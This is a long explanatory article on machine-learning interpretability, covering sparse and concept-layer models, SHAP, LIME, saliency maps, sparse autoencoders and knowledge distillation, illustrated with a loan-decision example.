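The most damaging test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". A model can get the pronoun right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender from the second. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where both rules work. The second rule always fails with two men or two women, but the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it could not have been relying on that rule. In 77 of Drori's 100 searches, the search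 found a circuit that met the target, and many of those circuits used the second rule.

Drori switched parts off by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI's researchers fixed them at their average values. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Drori says the results show a flaw in the search and are little evidence about whether training sparse models is a good idea.

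One way to avoid the search is to study individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight mattered, such as "near verbs of speech". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't:

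score = the smaller of (recovery where the rule applies) and (1 − recovery elsewhere)

Suppose restoring the weight where the rule applies undoes 80% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes 15%. The score is the smaller of 0.80 and 0.85 (1 − 0.15), so the rule scores 0.80, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half the text, because a rule that applied everywhere would not explain anything.

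| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. Sparse training clearly helped, and this result doesn't depend on finding the right circuit, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no short description that held up. Even a successful rule explains only when a weight matters, not what it does.

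Other researchers limit how many neurons fire and leave the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons outside attention, and only 8 can fire for any token. A language model described each of 100 neurons from texts that activated it strongly, then used the description to guess whether the neuron would fire on new texts. The guesses scored 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.605 for a dense model with the same prediction error, where random guessing would score 0.5. This test doesn't isolate a circuit either, so Drori's criticism doesn't affect it. Korznikov and colleagues also report circuits with a median of 12 neurons, but they found these by setting everything else to zero, which is how Drori obtained the misleading circuits.

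### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs left the transformer dense and made only its last step readable. Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues described in August 2026, has about 8 billion weights. For each position in a text, its transformer produces a list of numbers, and a final layer normally turns that list straight into a score for every possible token. Guide Labs inserted a concept layer between the two, which splits the list into three parts:

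list = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each of the 33,732 named concepts has its own fixed list of numbers, which the model multiplies by how active the concept is. The model also has about 100,000 unnamed concepts, learned without labels. The residual is whatever the concepts don't account for. Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, every token's score splits exactly into contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual.

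The three parts add up exactly because the residual is defined as the remainder, so they would do so even if the concepts were useless. A more important measure is the share of the score that the concepts account for, which Guide Labs puts at 87.6% on average. That figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, although the unnamed ones are also a side channel, if a more orderly one than the residual. If a token's score of 6 consists of 2.0 from named concepts, 3.2 from unnamed ones and 0.8 from the residual, the concepts' share is 5.2/6, or 87%. The share would be the same if the named concepts contributed 0.2 and the unnamed ones 5.0, but the explanation would then be nearly worthless to a reader.

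Madsen and colleagues tried training without a residual, which forces everything through the concepts, but they kept the residual because the model was much less capable without it. They later discouraged the model from using it by randomly dropping it more often during training. They also limited each position to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, so a reader has to examine at most 160 contributions per position.

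The named concepts come from an automated process. Language models tagged 44 million passages. Guide Labs then grouped the tags into concepts and trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus. Each label covers a passage of roughly 150 tokens or more and doesn't show which words express the concept, so Steerling has to learn that during training.

Guide Labs took precautions against leakage. Early in training, it fed the true concept labels into the final layer in place of the model's estimates, much as Koh and colleagues had done. It then gradually replaced the labels with the estimates, because true labels aren't available when the model is in use. By the end of a second phase of training, the model relied entirely on its own estimates, so the last part of training could again push hidden information into the concept values. Guide Labs also penalised overlap between named and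 unnamed concepts. This can stop the two groups from duplicating each other, but it can't guarantee that a concept called "sports" contains only information about sports.

If the model uses its concepts, amplifying one should change what it writes. In a test after the main training run, amplifying a concept brought the topic into the text slightly more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but made the writing much worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active however strongly the researchers amplified them. The researchers concluded that training had never included such changes, so they added short phases that trained the model to respond to them. In a trial run, this improved the results without noticeably harming the model's other abilities.

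### What stays hidden below the concepts

The concept layer shows that "unemployment" raised a word's score, but not why the model found unemployment in the text. The concept layer estimates each concept from numbers produced by dozens of attention and neuron layers, which are as hard to read as those in any other transformer. Guide Labs' definition of inherent interpretability allows for this because it covers only particular questions about an output.

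Guide Labs traces concepts back to the input words with a standard technique for linking a model's output to its input. The technique compares each word with a blank, an input that is common in Steerling's training, which consists of filling in blanks. It gives each word a score but does not explain the steps between the words and the concepts.

Guide Labs also tested whether people recognise its concepts. Nine people saw lists of words that appear unusually often in passages with a given label, without seeing the label itself. They invented names for 100 such concepts and rated how well the words hung together. In 55% of the responses they found a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5:

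| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' language model | 3.98 |
| Other participants | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the same subject area | 2.08 |

On a small sample, the automatic names were at least as good as names that people wrote. But the participants judged the names against words from labelled training texts and never saw an explanation of one of Steerling's outputs. The study therefore can't show that the model uses a concept in the way its name suggests, or that the explanations help anybody. To check the model itself, Guide Labs had a language model judge whether the words each concept promotes match its name, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5.

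All of this evidence comes from the company that built Steerling. The company reports its failures in unusual detail, which counts in its favour, but it also chose the measures.

### What readability costs a language model

The two main projects report very different losses of efficiency. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a matrix with a few scattered nonzero weights can't use most of that speed. On an H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks are about 16 times faster than everything else. The researchers expect to reduce the gap but not close it, and consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way.

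Readability was also hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Encouragingly, enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to read. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, lead researcher Leo Gao wrote that he sees having to train a special model as a downside, which the team accepted because the resulting circuits are so clean. The compute required has also led others to look for ways to make a finished dense network sparse, as in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

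Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, by contrast, describe the penalty for using a concept layer as small and fixed. They trained pairs of small models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the penalty didn't grow with scale, while their measures of interpretability improved. The layer also makes up a smaller share of larger models, falling from about 89% of a model with 10 million weights to only 4% of Steerling.

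That shrinking share also complicates the comparison, because the smallest concept models use most of their weights for the concept layer, so they start far behind and seem to catch up quickly. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that models with concepts would overtake ordinary ones if computing power were unlimited. That is hard to believe, and Madsen and colleagues think the curves for the concept models are probably too steep. Their better-fitting curve predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, slightly below the actual 2.72. The result supports a modest increase in error at small scale, but the pairs were all far smaller than Steerling, so the increase at 8 billion weights is an extrapolation.

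Steerling's benchmark results also leave it unclear whether the concept layer hurts performance. Steerling came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The difference in computing power could explain the whole gap, or the concept layer may have contributed to it. Steerling also fills in blanks, whereas most language models write one token after another, and some of its problems had nothing to do with concepts. During the main training run, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak because the training hid too many of the words. The second phase of training more than reversed this drop.

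Korznikov and colleagues report an intermediate figure, with their readable model needing eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same error. They estimate that cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 while keeping the error constant requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide, and suggest that larger models might manage this without losing ability. Their results so far cover only small models trained on children's stories, and the attention layers in their models are unconstrained.

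These estimates differ so much mainly because the two methods make different parts of the computation readable. OpenAI's researchers constrained every layer, which let them trace a quotation mark from the input to the prediction. Guide Labs constrained the last step and can list the concepts behind any word Steerling writes. A model like Steerling might show the lender, with little overhead, that "unemployment" counted against an applicant. If her letter never mentioned losing a job, finding out how the model arrived at that concept would take something closer to OpenAI's circuits. The weight-sparse models that researchers have studied so far, however, handle only Python code and simple stories.

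## Explaining a model after it has been trained

The lender already uses its loan network to decide applications, and retraining it with a readable layer would produce a different network. To learn why the existing network refused an applicant, someone has to study it as it is. They can change its inputs and watch the output, measure how steeply the output responds to each input, fit a simple model to its outputs for similar applicants, or examine the numbers inside it. Measuring that steepness and examining the internal numbers require access to the weights.

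### Shuffling the inputs

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when an analyst shuffles one column of the test data. It works on any model the analyst can query, provided the analyst also has the true labels. Suppose a lender's network misjudges 12% of test applicants. If the error rises to 19% when the lender shuffles the debt column and to 13% when it shuffles the late payments column, debt has an importance of 7 percentage points and late payments have an importance of 1.

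Shuffling is a problem because it creates records unlike any in the training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both pregnancy and gender. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

To see how much this matters, they simulated an outcome from ten features with known weights. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made both look more important than three other features with the same weight, and often more important than a feature with a larger weight. This happened with random forests and neural networks, but not with linear models. When the features were independent, all the rankings were right. The flexible models had not been trained on the combinations that shuffling created, so their predictions for them were little better than guesses.

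Hooker and Mentch recommend, as one alternative, removing the feature and retraining. This avoids impossible records, but it measures how much the feature adds to what can be predicted from the other features, which isn't quite the same as how much the original network uses it.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought several earlier methods together under the name SHAP, which treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

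The refused applicant owes $26,000 and has made two late payments. Suppose the lender compares her with someone who has the same income, $10,000 of debt and no late payments. The network's outputs for the four combinations are:

| | $10,000 of debt | $26,000 of debt |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Two late payments | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The lender starts from the comparison applicant's 0.05 and switches to the real applicant's values one feature at a time. If it switches debt first, the changes are

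debt: 0.78 − 0.05 = 0.73
late payments: 0.81 − 0.78 = 0.03

If it switches late payments first, they are

late payments: 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25
debt: 0.81 − 0.30 = 0.51

Each feature's Shapley value is its average over the two orders:

debt: (0.73 + 0.51) / 2 = 0.62
late payments: (0.03 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.14

The credits add up to the prediction, since 0.05 + 0.62 + 0.14 = 0.81. Changing one feature at a time had credited debt with 0.51 and late payments with 0.03, which left 0.22 that neither feature accounted for alone. Shapley values split that 0.22 equally between the two.

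With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order. It requires the model's output for every combination of switched and unswitched features. There are 8 combinations for three features, 2,048 for eleven and about 10³⁹ for 130, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive method has all three of these properties: the credits add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

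These properties don't determine whom to compare the applicant with. If the comparison applicant also had two late payments, late payments would get no credit and debt would get 0.51. SHAP usually averages over many people, using their values for the features that haven't been switched. This again creates impossible records unless the program takes correlations into account.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in a regression on Boston house prices, which average about 22.5 (in thousands of dollars). For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, the property tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. One of the predictions used to calculate that value was a price of about −1,000.

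One proposed remedy is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the observed range. In the same regression, this cut the permutation importance of a zoning variable from about 220 to 0.72. The problem was much smaller in a random forest, presumably because it predicts by averaging training cases and so can't return a price far outside theirs.

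### A limit on what credit can reveal

Without her late payments, an applicant's risk would fall by 0.03 at her current debt, but she might expect it to fall by 0.14 if she sees an attribution of 0.14 beside them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this kind of gap can be as bad as possible.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own curve. SHAP meets both conditions.

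The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the comparison group includes people outside the range she is asking about. The possible models must be flexible enough to behave in any chosen way within that range and follow connected straight-line pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large networks of max(0, …) neurons, like the lender's, can do this.

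Suppose someone uses the credits to decide whether more debt would raise or lower the applicant's risk. Under these assumptions, whatever rule they use,

worst-case chance of being right when it rises + worst-case chance of being right when it falls ≤ 1

A coin toss scores exactly 1, with a half in each case.

Two networks that use only debt could both return 0.81 at $26,000 and average 0.31 over the comparison group. Completeness would then fix the credit for debt at 0.50 in both. But around $26,000, more debt could raise the predicted risk in one network and lower it in the other. The credit can't distinguish the two because it depends on predictions for people with very different debts.

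This is a worst-case result. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, and it doesn't show that Shapley values mislead most applicants. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They trained ten networks on each and tested how well explanation methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near a case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

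The proposed remedy is to query the network directly. The applicant can find out what cutting her debt to $20,000 would do with one query, without assigning credit to each input. Broader questions take more queries. In one calculation, checking whether any of ten pixels affects an image model took roughly 20,000 queries for a 90% chance of detecting an effect, assuming the output couldn't change too abruptly.

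*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributing a prediction to features separately can fail even for very simple functions of correlated features. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead, so a lender might report one figure for debt and late payments together.

### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to an input, such as how fast the predicted risk would change if the debt changed very slightly. Computing it requires the weights, but one backward pass through the network gives the slope for every input at once. For an image, colouring each pixel by its slope produces a saliency map.

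A feature can be important even when its gradient is small. Suppose the risk for someone with two late payments rises steadily from 0.30 at $10,000 of debt to 0.81 at $20,000, then stays level. At $26,000 the gradient is zero, because a few dollars either way make no difference. Debt still accounts for the refusal, since cutting it to $10,000 would bring the risk down to 0.30.

A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope over the whole path from a comparison value and multiplying by the distance. Starting from $10,000, this gives

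(0.51 / 16,000) × 16,000 = 0.51

Starting from $20,000, it gives zero. Integrated gradients is also complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem covers it.

Saliency maps can look convincing even when they have little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map however many layers were randomized. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, randomization scrambled the signs of the scores, but a person could still make out the pictured bird in the map.

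*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the result of the sanity check depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the check on specially made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing shows only that a map depends on what the network has learned, not that the highlighted pixels are the ones the network relied on.

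### Fitting a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which imitates a model only around one case. For the refused applicant it works like this:

1. Make a few thousand altered copies of her record.
2. Get the network's prediction for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from her real record.
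4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted predictions, and read its coefficients.

LIME minimises the mismatch with the network plus a penalty for complexity, much as CORELS minimises error plus a penalty for each rule. It can treat the network as a black box, although in practice it needs some of the training data to determine how to vary each feature.

*Green LIME* (2025), which counted more than 1,000 articles on LIME, identifies instability as the most frequent criticism of the method. LIME generates the altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different, sometimes conflicting, coefficients. For this reason, a study described in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times for each patient.

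Repeated runs reduce the random variation, but the user must still choose how quickly the weights shrink with distance. On the curve described above, a narrow neighbourhood around $26,000 contains only the level stretch, so debt gets a coefficient of zero. A wide neighbourhood also includes the slope below $20,000, which makes debt look important. Each line is the best linear fit to the network over its own range. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that a good width is especially hard to choose when there are many features.

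Recent measurements suggest that LIME's stability also depends on the model. For models trained on German loan data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports a LIME stability index of 0.79 on a random forest but 0.64 on LightGBM, which adds up many small trees. LIME was less stable than SHAP in every case. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), LIME's stability on one type of model poorly predicted its stability on another, with a correlation of about 0.43. A lender that replaces its model would therefore have to test LIME again.

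### Hiding bias from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP both rely on artificial records, and a dishonest lender can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated against real people but made unbiased predictions on the artificial records that the two methods generate.

"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes a model that predicted reoffending from race alone, using the Broward County records. After the model was disguised, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every person in the test data. SHAP was harder to fool, but it still failed to rank race first in 84% of cases. For a model that judged German loan applicants only by gender, the disguise worked on 91% of applicants with LIME and 85% with SHAP. Disguising a model from SHAP sometimes changed its predictions. On the German data, the disguised model gave the same answer as the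 openly biased one 80% of the time.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but in a case like this a regulator could more simply compare the model's actual decisions for men and women. That would expose the discrimination, because the disguised model still discriminates against real applicants. A regulator that relied on the lender's SHAP values would probably miss the discrimination.

### Reading the numbers inside

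The remaining methods need access to a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from these activations. Suppose the lender's letter-reading network has a layer with 1,000 neurons. The lender records their activations for several thousand letters, labels each letter with the applicant's gender, and trains a linear probe to predict gender from the 1,000 activations.

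If the probe is right 90% of the time, the layer contains information about gender, but the loan decision may not depend on it. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs raise this objection to probes. To find out whether the decision depends on that information, the lender would have to change it inside the network and see whether the decisions changed.

Someone has to choose what a probe looks for. A sparse autoencoder instead searches for recurring patterns without being given any labels. It approximates each list of activations x as a sum of fixed directions d, each multiplied by a strength z:

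x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty that keeps most of the strengths at zero. The dictionary of directions is often at least 32 times as large as the list, but at most a few hundred directions are active at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction most strongly and give the direction a name, such as "legal terminology". Steerling-8B also has named directions, but it has to make its predictions through them, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes a network that was trained without the autoencoder.

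In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the patterns they are supposed to find. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of their variation. But three of the four found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth found 43%.

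Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so the researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions that had to keep each direction close to a random starting point. If the usual scores measured genuine discoveries, the restricted versions should have done much worse:

| Measure | Trained freely | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| How well a description predicts when a direction is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
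| How well a single direction identifies a topic or sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly changing directions edits a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Each restricted direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, so the directions weren't completely random. When the researchers fixed them entirely, the editing score dropped to about 0.6 and the approximation of the activations became much worse. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of directions, some will match a given topic by chance. They present the results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders. For now, a sensible-looking name and a good score are weak evidence that the network itself uses a direction.

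### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even a perfectly faithful explanation is limited to the one model it describes, and the lender could have trained another. Suppose two networks each misjudge 100 of 1,000 test applicants, but never the same ones. They are equally accurate but disagree about 200 people. Because debt and late payments tend to go together, one network may rely mainly on debt and the other on late payments. An applicant whom both networks refuse could then receive two different explanations, each faithful to its own network.

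Something similar happened with the Boston house prices. With restricted shuffling, property tax and access to highways were the most important features for both the regression and the neural network. For the random forest, they were the number of rooms and a measure of residents' social status. The three models explained between 80% and 92% of the variation in prices, so some of the disagreement may come from the less accurate ones.

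Borgonovo and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to report a feature's importance across the whole Rashomon set. If the importance of debt ranged from 1 to 9 percentage points among the accurate models, the data wouldn't be enough to determine how much debt matters. Allen and colleagues suggest an easier check for scientists, who can train several types of model and see whether the explanations agree.

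Agreement of this kind supports a claim about borrowers in general. The refused applicant doesn't need it to find out why this network refused her, though she may well object that an equally accurate network would have approved her. Equally accurate readable models can also disagree about an applicant, so multiplicity doesn't favour either approach.

### The case for explaining afterwards

An unreliable explanation can still be a useful hypothesis. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME indicated that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The researchers could then check the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them about atheism. This count was the evidence of a serious flaw in the data, but without LIME the researchers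 might never have thought to check that word.

Madsen and colleagues make the same point about drug research in their paper on the intrinsic and post hoc paradigms. Scientists there use importance scores to choose which parts of a genetic sequence to study in the lab. The paper also argues that explanations can reveal biases nobody thought to measure. A fairness test only covers characteristics that somebody has chosen and recorded in advance, but an explanation might show that a hiring model gives a lot of weight to the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club".

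This defence is stronger when an explanation points to a problem than when it doesn't. If LIME suggests that a loan network relies on gender, the lender can test the claim. But an explanation that omits gender gives the lender nothing specific to test, and the results from Slack and colleagues show that the network may still rely on gender.

Researchers with access to the weights can test a causal claim by changing the network's internal numbers. In the editing test in the table above, they take a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. This is direct evidence that the altered numbers affect the model's answer about the country but not its answer about the language. It doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the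 network's natural units, since directions kept near random ones passed the test just as well.

People also need post hoc methods for practical reasons. If a model already in use has harmed somebody, replacing it with a readable one won't explain what happened. In their survey of methods for language models, Madsen and colleagues note that courts may need explanations after the fact, and that banks already audit their models after building them. Post hoc methods also leave a model's accuracy unchanged. None of this is evidence that the methods work, and Madsen and colleagues concede elsewhere that post hoc explanation has had few success stories.

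Finally, some defenders accept that explanations are inexact but argue that they can still be useful. Philosophers of science make a similar case for idealisations. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, yet it gives a good estimate of the pressure in a tyre and helps people understand why the pressure rises with temperature. Lundberg and Lee define an explanation of a complex model as an "interpretable approximation" of it. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, so they aim for one that holds for inputs close to the case being explained.

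As with the gas law, people using such an explanation need to know roughly when it fails. Engineers can rely on the gas law because they know it becomes inaccurate in certain conditions, such as when a gas is close to condensing. LIME can estimate how closely its simple model matches the network on the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users this estimate. A lender could also state the range, telling the applicant that small changes to her debt make no difference while it is between $20,000 and $30,000, but that the explanation doesn't cover smaller debts, so she would know to ask what happens at $15,000.

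## How distillation works and how closely a student follows its teacher

LIME fits a simple model to a network's outputs around one applicant, whereas distillation fits a student to the teacher's outputs for applicants of every kind. The student can be anything from a short rule list to another neural network. Most researchers who have measured how well students copy their teachers used neural-network students, because they wanted models that needed less computation rather than models that were easier to read. Their results matter for interpretability too, because anyone who reads a student to learn about its teacher relies on the student being an accurate copy.

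### Training on another model's answers

The lender would distil its loan network in four steps:

1. Train the network on old loans as usual. This is the teacher.
2. Choose the applications that the student will learn from.
3. Run the teacher on each application and record its output, such as a 0.81 probability of default.
4. Train the student until its outputs are close to the recorded ones.

The applications in step 2 can be the old loans again, or recent ones whose outcome nobody knows yet, because the teacher supplies the answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. They found that reusing the original training data works well, especially if the student also learns a little from the true labels. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

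loss = α × (mismatch with the labels) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the teacher)

The usual measure of mismatch is cross-entropy, which multiplies each outcome's target probability by minus the logarithm of the student's probability and adds the results. Suppose an applicant did default, the teacher gave her a probability of 0.81, and the student currently gives her 0.70. Then

mismatch with the label: −ln 0.70 = 0.36
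mismatch with the teacher: −0.81 × ln 0.70 − 0.19 × ln 0.30 = 0.52

The mismatch with the label shrinks as the student's output rises towards 1, but the mismatch with the teacher is smallest at 0.81. The weight on the label, α, therefore determines where between 0.81 and 1 the output settles. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary training. Hinton and colleagues usually got their best results with a much lower weight on the labels than on the teacher.

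### Temperature and soft targets

Hinton and colleagues also adjusted how confident the teacher's answers look. A network that chooses among several outcomes first computes a score for each and then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of outcome i = e^(scoreᵢ / T) / (sum of e^(score / T) over all outcomes)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose a version of the lender's network distinguishes three outcomes and gives an applicant scores of 4, 2 and 0:

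| Outcome | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays on time | 4 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Repays late | 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Defaults | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The order of the outcomes stays the same, but at the higher temperature the unlikely ones have enough probability to affect the student's training. Teacher and student both use the raised temperature during training, and the student returns to a temperature of 1 afterwards. Raising T also shrinks the effect of the teacher's part of the loss on the weights, roughly in proportion to 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply that part by T² to keep it in balance with the part that uses the labels.

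These softened probabilities, or soft targets, contain information that labels lack. In one of their examples, a network that reads handwritten digits gives an image a probability of almost 1 of being a 2, one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. For another image of a 2, the last two probabilities might be reversed. Both images have the label "2", but the tiny probabilities show which one looks more like a 3. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities are too small to matter. At 20, the 3 would get about half the probability of the 2 for the first image, and the 7 about a third.

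To test the effect, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the test digits and a smaller one that made 146. When they trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned that 3s never occur. After they raised its bias toward answering "3", it misread only 14. They chose the size of that increase using the test set, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should, but the student could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

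The lender can expect less from soft targets because, with only two outcomes, each target is a single number. That number can still distinguish a borderline defaulter at 0.55 from an obvious one at 0.99, though both have the same label. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) warns that if the teacher performs too well and too confidently, its soft targets start to look like ordinary labels and distillation becomes pointless.

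### Agreement and accuracy

Fidelity and accuracy are easy to confuse because people often express both as a percentage of test cases. Suppose the lender's network is right about 850 of 1,000 test applicants, and a student gives the same yes-or-no answer for 900 of them. With two possible answers, the student is wrong whenever it departs from a correct teacher and right whenever it departs from a mistaken one. If all 100 disagreements are cases that the teacher got right, the student is right about

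850 − 100 = 750

If they are all cases that the teacher got wrong, it is right about

850 + 100 = 950

So a student with 90% fidelity to an 85% accurate teacher can be anywhere from 75% to 95% accurate.

High agreement doesn't prove copying either. Two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of cases, even if they were trained independently, because each is wrong on only 5%. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three independent models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with the best on at least 70%, although neither copied it.

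Counting matching answers also ignores confidence. If the lender refuses anyone scored above 0.5, a teacher's 0.81 and a student's 0.51 count as agreement. Researchers therefore often also report a divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that a student can predict about as well as its teacher yet differ substantially from it in how reliable its probabilities are.

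### Students that could have matched and didn't

Stanton and colleagues examined how closely a distilled student matches its teacher when there are no obvious obstacles. They gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so it had the capacity to match the teacher perfectly, and set α to 0, so it learned only from the teacher.

This worked on handwritten digits. They trained a small teacher on just 200 images, so it was about 85% accurate and made plenty of mistakes for the student to copy. They then distilled it using 60,000 digit images and up to about 700,000 more images of handwritten characters. With enough of the additional images, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of test images.

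On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the same approach failed. The networks were larger, with 56 layers. Even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images, student and teacher agreed on less than 80% of test photographs. With little extra data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it wasn't a perfect copy, and its accuracy fell as its fidelity rose. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, whose averaged predictions were better than any single network's, fidelity and accuracy rose together, but a large gap remained between student and teacher.

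Other kinds of data gave similar results. The figures below are for IMDB film reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative, and ImageNet, a large set of photographs:

| Data | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
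| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

To find out how much of this agreement came from copying, Stanton and colleagues distilled other students in the same way from an unrelated teacher. On CIFAR-100, these students in many cases agreed with the original teacher nearly as often as its own students did, so much of the agreement must have come from student and teacher both being good at the task.

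The researchers suspected two causes. One was that the student had been trained on too few of the teacher's answers, so many different students could fit the data equally well and still disagree on new photographs. To test this, they rotated, recoloured and blended the images, and in another experiment used photographs that the teacher had not been trained on. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, the best image treatment reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for simple flips and crops at the same temperature. More or better data helped too little for a lack of data to be the main cause.

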